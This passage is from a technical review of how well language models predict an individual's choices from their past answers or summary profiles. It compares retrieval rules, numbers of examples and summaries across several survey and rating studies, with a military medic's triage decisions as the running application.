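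The simplest of the four prompt types contained 34 background facts about the person, such as age, income bracket and household type. The second added a profile that GPT-5.4 had written from the person's earlier answers. The last two also included some of those answers word for word, which the software retrieved by shared words for one type and by embedding similarity for the other. The table shows the percentage of answers that each model predicted exactly.

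| Task and model | Background | Background and profile | With word-based retrieval | With embedding-based retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring surveys, GPT-5.4 | 50.7% | 52.1% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Recurring surveys, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.6% | 49.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Recurring surveys, Gemini 3 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| One-off surveys, GPT-5.4 | 44.6% | 45.5% | 45.1% | 45.2% |
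| One-off surveys, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 44.3% |
| One-off surveys, Gemini 3 Flash | 45.8% | 46.7% | 45.9% | 46.2% |

With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 predicted 47.8% of answers in the recurring surveys and 44.5% in the one-off ones.

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison of retrieval rules for real people, because the person, the model and the number of retrieved answers are the same in both. The two rules never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, which is about the size of the standard errors. A developer could therefore use simple word matching and expect much the same result on data like these. But both rules select questions on similar subjects and may often select the same ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether a rule based on attribute relevance would do better.

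Adding retrieved answers to the profile raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points on the recurring surveys. On the one-off surveys, it made almost no difference for Claude and slightly lowered accuracy for the other two models. Perhaps the person's record contained little about the more unusual topics, such as their WhatsApp contacts, so the retrieved answers were only loosely related. The study had no condition with randomly chosen answers, so the gain on the recurring surveys might have come from seeing some of the person's answers in full, whether or not they were relevant.

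The retrieval procedure may also have hidden some of the benefit. To save time, the software retrieved one set of past answers for each batch of up to 20 questions, ranking each answer by its total similarity to all the questions in the batch. For example, an answer with a similarity of 0.9 to one question and 0.2 to each of the other 19 totals 4.7. An answer with a similarity of 0.3 to all 20 totals 6.0 and ranks higher, though it may not help much with any of them. A triage system that retrieves cases for one scenario at a time would avoid this problem.

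Retrieval improved the overall distribution of answers more clearly than it improved predictions for individuals. On the recurring surveys, the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the panel's fell from 0.338 with the profile alone to 0.306 with embedding-based retrieval. This improvement is more useful to a pollster than to a developer who needs to predict one medic's choices. The models were also least accurate for people whose answers were unusual, so they may struggle to reproduce the choices of a medic who disagrees with most colleagues.

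### When retrieved choices don't help

Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested retrieval on their task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a user prefers. They showed the model zero, one, three or five of the user's past choices from similar conversations. The data came from PRISM and from Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Random guessing would be right half the time.

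| What the model saw | PRISM, GPT-OSS-120B | PRISM, Llama 3.3 70B | Arena, GPT-OSS-120B | Arena, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past choices | 56.3% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| One retrieved choice | 54.4% | 55.8% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Three retrieved choices | 56.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| Five retrieved choices | 56.5% | 56.2% | 62.4% | 64.1% |
| EpiPersona's description | 59.4% | 59.2% | 66.1% | 65.0% |

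Retrieval did worse than no personalization in nine of the twelve comparisons, once by only a hundredth of a point, and was never clearly better. Most of the differences are within the margins of error, about 1.3 points on PRISM and 4 points on Arena. Still, if similar past choices were a strong guide to a user's preferences, a clear benefit should have appeared in at least one comparison. The experiment varied the number of examples but not the retrieval rule, so it can't show whether another rule would have worked.

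One possible reason is that a preference between two long replies is hard to interpret. A user might choose a reply because it is shorter, kinder or more accurate, and a single choice in a similar conversation doesn't show which. The model's default behavior already reflects what people generally like, and an ambiguous example could make it worse.

EpiPersona combines many choices to try to avoid this. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to turn a user's past choices into number vectors and replace each vector with the nearest entry in a shared list of preference types (256 entries for PRISM, 64 for Arena). The model then describes what the user would probably want in the new conversation, and a second model uses that description to predict the choice. With GPT-OSS-120B making the prediction, this method scored 2.9 points higher on PRISM and 3.6 higher on Arena than prompting with five retrieved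 choices, for users who weren't in the training data. The system was trained and had access to more of the user's history, so its gain isn't evidence for a better way to select a few examples.

In another part of the study, however, EpiPersona and two methods that summarize a user's preferences in text all predicted better when the new conversation resembled the user's earlier ones. When the conversations were dissimilar, accuracy fell by about 4 points for EpiPersona and by 14 and 18 points for the text-based methods. A medic's past choices may likewise be a poor guide to an unfamiliar kind of emergency, whichever rule selects them.

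### Choosing examples as a set

The rules so far mostly rank past choices one by one. Researchers have had some success choosing the examples as a set, but they tested this on tasks with correct answers, where there is no target person to match.

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* introduces a method called TopicK, which scores an example *d* for question *x* as

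*r*(*x*, *d*) = Σₜ (need for topic *t* in *x*) · (coverage of *t* in *d*) / (model's knowledge of *t*)

The method measures the model's knowledge of a topic by its accuracy on questions about that topic without any examples. An example scores highly if it covers a topic that the question requires and on which the model has low accuracy. After each pick, topics that the chosen examples already cover no longer add to the score. The full method also adds ordinary similarity to the score.

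The table compares rules for choosing examples, tested on medical exam questions. Each column uses one model and a fixed number of examples, eight for Llama and five for the other models.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 58.3% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Random | 59.2% | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 67.9% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| Set chosen to cover the question's text | 68.9% | 71.7% | 75.5% |
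| TopicK | 70.2% | 72.4% | 78.6% |

Nearest neighbors beat random examples by 3 to 9 points, and TopicK added another 2 to 4. On these questions, two of the three models gained more from using similar examples instead of random ones than from also choosing those examples as a set.

These gains may not carry over to a person's choices, because an example in an exam task can supply a missing fact. One test question in the study concerns the name for organisms that mainly eat plants, and TopicK chose an example about what herbivores eat, which nearly gives away the answer. A medic's decision about a fuel fire is only evidence of what the medic values, so it can't supply the answer to the case of the thief in the same way.

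The scoring formula could still be adapted by replacing topics with attributes and the model's knowledge with its success at predicting this medic's choices. Suppose the model, without examples, correctly predicts 90% of the medic's choices in cases about severity but only 40% in cases about blame. Dividing by those figures would give blame 2.25 times as much weight as severity (0.9/0.4). The prompt would then concentrate on how the medic differs from the model's default. The developer would need enough labeled cases of each kind to estimate the percentages, and nobody in these studies tested this version.

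#### Smaller gains in longer tasks

Gupta and colleagues compared rules for choosing which examples to give agents that run errands in apps. They gave GPT-4o two worked examples each time. Each kind of errand had three variants.

| Rule for choosing two examples | Tasks completed | Errands completed in all three variants |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.9% | 33.9% |
| Ranked one by one | 64.9% | 50.0% |
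| Chosen as a set | 65.8% | 53.6% |

The bottom two rows use the same kind of text matching, so the difference between them comes from choosing the examples together. That difference is small, amounting in the last column to two more kinds of errand, out of 56, for which the agent completed every variant. Switching from random to relevant examples made a much larger difference.

#### One fixed set for every question

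A developer can also choose one set of examples and reuse it for every new case. In their study of many-shot prompts, Zhang, Li and colleagues looked for 128 examples that would together have nearly the same effect on training as the full dataset. They calculated each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would adjust a small model, and then built up a set whose average gradient was close to the average for all the data.

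Compared with random examples, this raised the average score across nine datasets from 53.2% to 58.1% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 54.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 70B. About 70% of Qwen's gain came from two of the datasets. On five commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the gains were 1.3 to 2.3 points.

Two rules that ranked examples individually did worse than random selection. One chose the examples whose wording overlapped most with the rest of the data, and it averaged 44.1% with Qwen. The other chose the examples that best indicated the overall task, but on some datasets the answers in its selection were very lopsided. The equivalent mistake with a medic's past choices would be to fill the prompt with the most typical cases, which might nearly all show the worst injuries coming first.

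The advantage of careful selection shrank on three of four datasets when the prompt grew to 1,024 examples. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the advantage fell from 15.7 points to 3.9.

When a medic's record is too long to include in full, the researchers' combined approach may be more useful. They added four examples retrieved for each question to the fixed set of 128, which improved results on most of the datasets. A developer could include the same varied set of the medic's choices in every prompt and add a few relevant to the new case.

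## How many examples, and whether a summary can replace them

After choosing a retrieval rule, a developer still has to decide how many past choices to put in the prompt. A summary profile, a short description that a model infers from those choices, might replace them and take up less space. The medical studies are too small to show how accuracy changes with the number of examples, so the best evidence comes from large surveys and rating tasks.

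### Measuring what examples reveal

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used six datasets in which each person gave several opinions or ratings. A language model, called the decoder, predicted a person's ratings from their demographics, up to 32 of their past ratings, a summary profile, or no information about them.

Accuracy counts only whether the model's top answer was right. The researchers also wanted to credit a model for being more confident in a right answer, so they measured its loss:

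loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual answer)

The information in a set of examples is the average loss without them minus the average loss with them. Suppose examples raise a model's predicted probability that a medic will treat the bystander from 50% to 80%. If the medic does treat the bystander, the loss falls by 0.47, from 0.69 to 0.22. If the medic treats the gunman instead, the loss rises by 0.92, to 1.61. Examples that make the model this confident are therefore useful only if it is right more than about two times in three.

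The table shows accuracy on the four large datasets.

| What the decoder saw | US political opinions | Hate speech | Toxic chatbot conversations | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 59.2% |
| Demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% | – |
| 1 past rating | 53.9% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 56.1% | 72.5% | 74.1% | 70.6% |
| Up to 4 | 58.0% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
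| Up to 8 | 60.0% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Up to 16 | 61.4% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Up to 32 | 62.3% | 76.3% | – | 77.9% |
| Summary profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% | 77.3% |

Past ratings carried the most information on all four datasets, with diminishing returns. Eight ratings provided 74% to 87% as much information as the largest number used. The gains may shrink partly because some people had fewer than 32 ratings available. That can't explain the toxicity results, though, because those raters had judged about 400 conversations each.

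Demographics added almost nothing except on political opinions, where ideology alone raised accuracy to 59.2%. A medic's age or rank would help only if it predicted the medic's priorities as well as ideology predicts political views.

The moral judgments stand out because a single example raised accuracy by nine points. Each "rater" in that dataset is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, so one judgment can reveal most of what there is to know about it. A medic who weighs several considerations would require more examples.

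The results on the two small datasets were noisy. On chatbot preferences, accuracy was 58.0% with eight past choices and 56.6% with none, and the margins of error were about two points. Zhang and colleagues likewise found little benefit from retrieved choices on data from the same source.

These curves don't transfer directly to an ordinary prompt, because Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on half the people in each dataset before testing it on the other half. The decoder could therefore learn which ratings go together, for example that someone who tolerates insults also tends to tolerate crude jokes. A model without this fine-tuning has to guess at such connections. Summary profiles performed worse with decoders that hadn't been fine-tuned. The kidney study, which prompted models without fine-tuning them, also found little benefit from examples.

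### What a summary keeps

Sorensen and colleagues produced the profiles by giving another model, the encoder, some of a person's ratings and asking it to list that person's values and beliefs. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 71% to 94% of the information in the largest set of examples.

That comparison may favor the summaries, because the encoder had access to all the ratings set aside for describing a person, while the decoder received at most 16 or 32 of them as examples. On the toxicity data, a typical profile drew on about 200 ratings. A profile written from only the same 16 ratings might have retained less information.

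The quality of the encoder also matters a great deal. Profiles written by Gemma 2 27B kept 76% of the information on political opinions but only 33% on hate speech. On toxicity, predictions were worse with its profiles than with no information about the person.

A summary can also attribute the wrong reasons to someone. The encoder's instructions allowed speculation as long as the list was exhaustive. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. A reader who saw only the profile couldn't tell that the encoder had guessed, and the same is true of the reasons a model infers for single choices.

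A profile has the advantage that the medic can read and correct it. Edits should also have fairly predictable effects. Given two contrasting profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, so the effects of smaller edits may be harder to predict.

### Five hundred answers per person

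The Twin-2K-500 dataset, the source of the 82% test-retest figure in the theory section, allows a test with much longer histories. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering questions on personality, reasoning, money and politics. Toubia and colleagues held out 88 questions, which cover whether to buy 40 products and classic experiments on biases in judgment. A model scored 71.72% with the full history in the prompt and 68.02% with a summary instead.

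These scores give partial credit, so predicting 4 when the person answered 5 on a five-point scale earns 75%. A model can do well by predicting a typical answer for everyone. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models on new questions and found accuracy of 74.8% with the full history, 74.6% with 14 demographic facts and 73.4% with no information about the person. The full history did help more with predicting whose answers would be higher or lower than other people's.

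Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these two abilities by subtracting the average human answer to each question, which leaves each person's difference from the average. If people rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average and one person rates it at 80, the difference is 20. A model that predicts 60 for everyone gets 80% credit for that person without using any information about them. In all of the paper's four datasets, predicting the average scored higher than the language model did.

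Because Twin-2K-500 asked some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could also estimate how much of these differences was noise. About 39% of the variation was noise, and the other 61% was stable. The language model explained only 5.3% of the variation. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

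The histories contained more information than the language model used. A simple statistical model explained 15.4% of the variation from the same records, almost three times as much as the language model did. However, the statistical model could also learn from other participants' answers to each held-out question. Giving it the same advantage in predicting a medic's decisions would require several colleagues to answer the same scenarios.

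On ten questions about which policies people supported, the language model recovered question-specific differences that accounted for 13.4% of the variation, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. The gap may exist because the histories included people's political views, but Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the histories lacked information relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use it. If relevance explains the gap, a few triage choices about blame would probably be more useful for predicting a decision in the case of the thief than hundreds of answers about personality.

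### Seven answers instead of the full history

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested a much smaller selection on the 40 purchase decisions. Their software read the descriptions and prices of 20 products and proposed six considerations that might affect whether people buy them. It then tested each consideration on 20 people and kept two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. Seven survey answers in total represented these two considerations. The software also wrote a rule for when each one should apply.

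The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on 30 new people and 20 new products. Participants had answered the questions twice, weeks apart. Replacing the full history with the seven answers and the rule raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% on the first set of answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% on the second. Even the improved accuracy was well below the 85% rate at which participants agreed with their own earlier answers.

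Accuracy depended on which considerations the software kept. When the researchers substituted two that had failed the earlier test, accuracy fell back to about the level reached with the full history.

However, some of the gain may not depend on the individual. Deng and colleagues also fitted decision trees to the same data. A tree that used the seven answers and facts about the products scored 65.8% whether the answers came from the right person or someone else, so it was evidently predicting from the products alone. A second tree, which used a score for each of the two considerations, reached 68.5% with the right person's scores and 65.2% with someone else's, so those scores did contain some personal information. The researchers didn't report this swap for the language model, so its improvement could come partly from general advice about when people buy things.

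The approach also failed on the questions about biases in judgment, where none of the nine proposed considerations detectably improved on a prompt with no personal information.

### A better-organized summary

Toubia and colleagues' summary lowered accuracy, but a later one raised it. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) used a three-part summary of the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. For 100 participants, this summary was more accurate than the full history by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 with the larger GPT-5.4 mini.

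Ye and colleagues also had the same model write an ordinary summary of the same length for each person. The three-part summary scored 1.05 points higher than the ordinary one with nano, but the 0.57-point difference with mini was not statistically significant. Deleting the section headings made no significant difference, so the content seems to matter more than the labels. Most of the benefit came from the section on what the person values, such as their budget and attitude to risk. The section on how they make decisions added no significant overall benefit.

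The gains came largely from the purchase decisions, which made up a third of the scored items. When the researchers gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the overall advantage over the full history remained significant only with mini. The study still suggests that a summary of a medic should focus on how the medic prioritizes patients and leave out general remarks about whether the medic is analytical or decisive.

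### Longer and shorter histories

*Synthetic Personalities* measured accuracy with much longer histories, using 500 people from a German household survey and 183 held-out questions. Every prompt contained 38 background facts, and the researchers added other answers in four equal batches. The table shows accuracy, again with partial credit, for models that answered without reasoning first.

| Answers in the prompt | Qwen 3 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
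|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 70.6% | 72.2% | 68.7% |
| 220 | 70.6% | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| 402 | 73.2% | 73.9% | 72.6% |
| 584 | 75.4% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| 766 | 76.2% | 77.3% | 75.5% |
| Summary of all 766 | 75.9% | 72.5% | 65.7% |

Qwen scored 65% to 66% with no information about the person, so the full history raised its score by about ten points. The improvement was largest on questions where a typical answer did not predict the person's answer well.

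Oddly, the first 182 extra answers added almost nothing, but later ones helped. The researchers divided the questions at random between the prompt and the test, which may explain this pattern. The more answers the prompt contained, the more likely it was to include one closely related to a test question. If so, the models needed hundreds of answers only because nobody had picked out the relevant ones.

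The study tested picking examples by starting with the questions that divided the population most evenly, on the theory that these reveal more about an individual. This worked no better than a random order. The researchers didn't test picking examples by their relevance to the question at hand, which they note might work better.

Replacing the examples with a summary lowered Qwen's accuracy very little but lowered Ministral's by almost ten points, partly because the summary lost detail. One participant had rated a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away as "does not apply at all", the lowest of six levels. Her summary included only that she does not get annoyed. Similarly, a summary of a medic's choices could reduce "treated the comrade first unless the stranger was dying" to "favors comrades".

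At the other extreme, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used no more than seven past ratings per person in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*. The 301 participants were young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting on five-point scales. The models predicted three of each person's ratings. Given only a description of the smoker, GPT-5 predicted 37.6% of the ratings for a message's content exactly. Adding the person's seven other ratings raised this to 45.3%. Examples from other participants did not help.

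Accuracy was about as high with one past rating as with seven. This probably reflects how people use rating scales. Someone who calls one message "very good" may call most of them "very good", and a model can pick up that habit from a single example. Choosing between two patients doesn't involve a scale, so one past choice probably won't help as much with triage.

When the case bank is small, a language model may add little to looking up the nearest past case. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, compared three language models with simple rules that predict a person's answer from their answer to the most similar question. The models were mostly more accurate, but their accuracy fell as they saw fewer of the person's answers, and in one of the two surveys it fell to the level of the simple rules.

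### When the whole history fits

Since a medic's whole record would usually fit in the prompt, the developer could include everything and skip retrieval.

Prompt length is a weak reason to use a summary instead of the full examples. The full German histories averaged about 14,900 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the summaries about 5,400. That difference adds up over millions of predictions, but a medic's record is much shorter than either the German or the American histories.

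Irrelevant answers may distract the model, though the evidence is mixed. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering in the German study, its accuracy fell from 74.8% with background facts alone to 70.5% with the first batch of answers added, then rose to 78.8% with the full history. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) found that ten core answers worked about as well as a full interview. The ten answers scored 40.1% and the full interview 39.9% in a group of 20 people, and 39.1% and 40.2% in a group of 26. Neither version clearly beat a prompt with no personal information, so the test is weak evidence about distraction. Jia and colleagues found only small differences between a summary alone and a summary with retrieved answers.

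A compromise is to include all the examples and point out the relevant ones. The prompt in *SCBO* (2026), a method for predicting survey answers, contains a shared bank of the person's answers and lists the most closely related ones beside each new question. It tells the model to rely on those first and use the rest as background. For a medic, the list could include past choices that involved blame, while the unlisted choices would still show what the medic does when nobody is at fault.

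Privacy is a stronger reason to select examples. The Twin-2K-500 histories include answers about depression, anxiety, income and religion, which are unnecessary for predicting whether someone will buy fruit juice. The seven answers that Deng and colleagues used concern only spending and brands. The German survey's license ruled out commercial models, so the researchers had to run smaller ones on their own hardware. A military developer might face similar limits. Summaries don't necessarily solve the problem, because a list of someone's inferred values can reveal more than the choices used to infer them.

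Background facts raise the same concern. *Necessary for What?* (2026) uses a design that could help developers decide which facts to include. It keeps eight of a person's past answers fixed and changes only the demographic information, so any change in the predictions must come from that information. If a medic's religion made no difference once the prompt contained their choices, the developer could leave it out.

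Selection also makes a decision easier to inspect. Deng and colleagues trace one prediction about a supermarket's own-brand chicken wings. The participant's answers showed a strong dislike of mainstream brands and mixed signals about spending, so the rule implied "no", which was the participant's actual answer. With the full history, the model had predicted "yes", and it was hard to tell which of the hundreds of answers was responsible. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that even the short trace doesn't prove the model reasoned that way internally.

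### What counts as enough

The number of examples needed varies widely between studies. One rating was nearly enough for the smokers, eight provided most of the benefit for Sorensen and colleagues' trained decoder, and the German curves were still rising slightly after 584 answers. It is still possible to work out what the number depends on.

One factor is the number of attributes on which people differ. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into a few types, each with its own profile. For toxicity, two types captured 60% of the information in people's past ratings, and eight captured 93%. Those raters differed mainly in how much offensive language they tolerated, which a few ratings can reveal. For the moral judgments, which covered thousands of separate values, eight types captured only 23%.

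Noise is another. With *q* again standing for how often a person takes their favored option, a choice between two options can provide at most

*I*(*q*) = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits of information, where one bit is enough to rule out half the possibilities. A perfectly consistent person provides up to 1 bit per choice. At *q* = 90% the limit is 0.53 bits, and at 80% it is 0.28. Dividing the information needed to identify a profile by this limit gives a rough minimum number of choices. The table does this for profiles with seven levels per attribute.

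| Attributes | *q* = 100% | *q* = 90% | *q* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 6 | 17 | 32 | 61 |

These figures assume that every question is as informative as possible. If half the medic's past choices were as uninformative as the one about the first roadside bomb, the figures would double. A medic with six attributes and *q* at 90% would then need at least 64 choices, more than Cohn and colleagues thought practical to collect for each scenario.

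A developer may need fewer examples than this, because predicting most of a medic's choices doesn't require an exact profile. But the calculation assumes ideal use of the evidence, and language models have generally fallen well short of that, even with the 100 examples in the appointment study.

The practical way to find how many examples are enough is to test predictions for the people and scenarios in question with one, two, four, eight and 16 past choices, stopping when more no longer help. One medic can't supply enough data for this. With 20 held-out choices and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is nearly ten percentage points, far larger than the gain from doubling the number of examples in most of these studies. Pooling ten medics with 20 held-out choices each would reduce it to about three points. The result would be a rough average for medics, and one with unusual or inconsistent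 priorities would probably need more examples.
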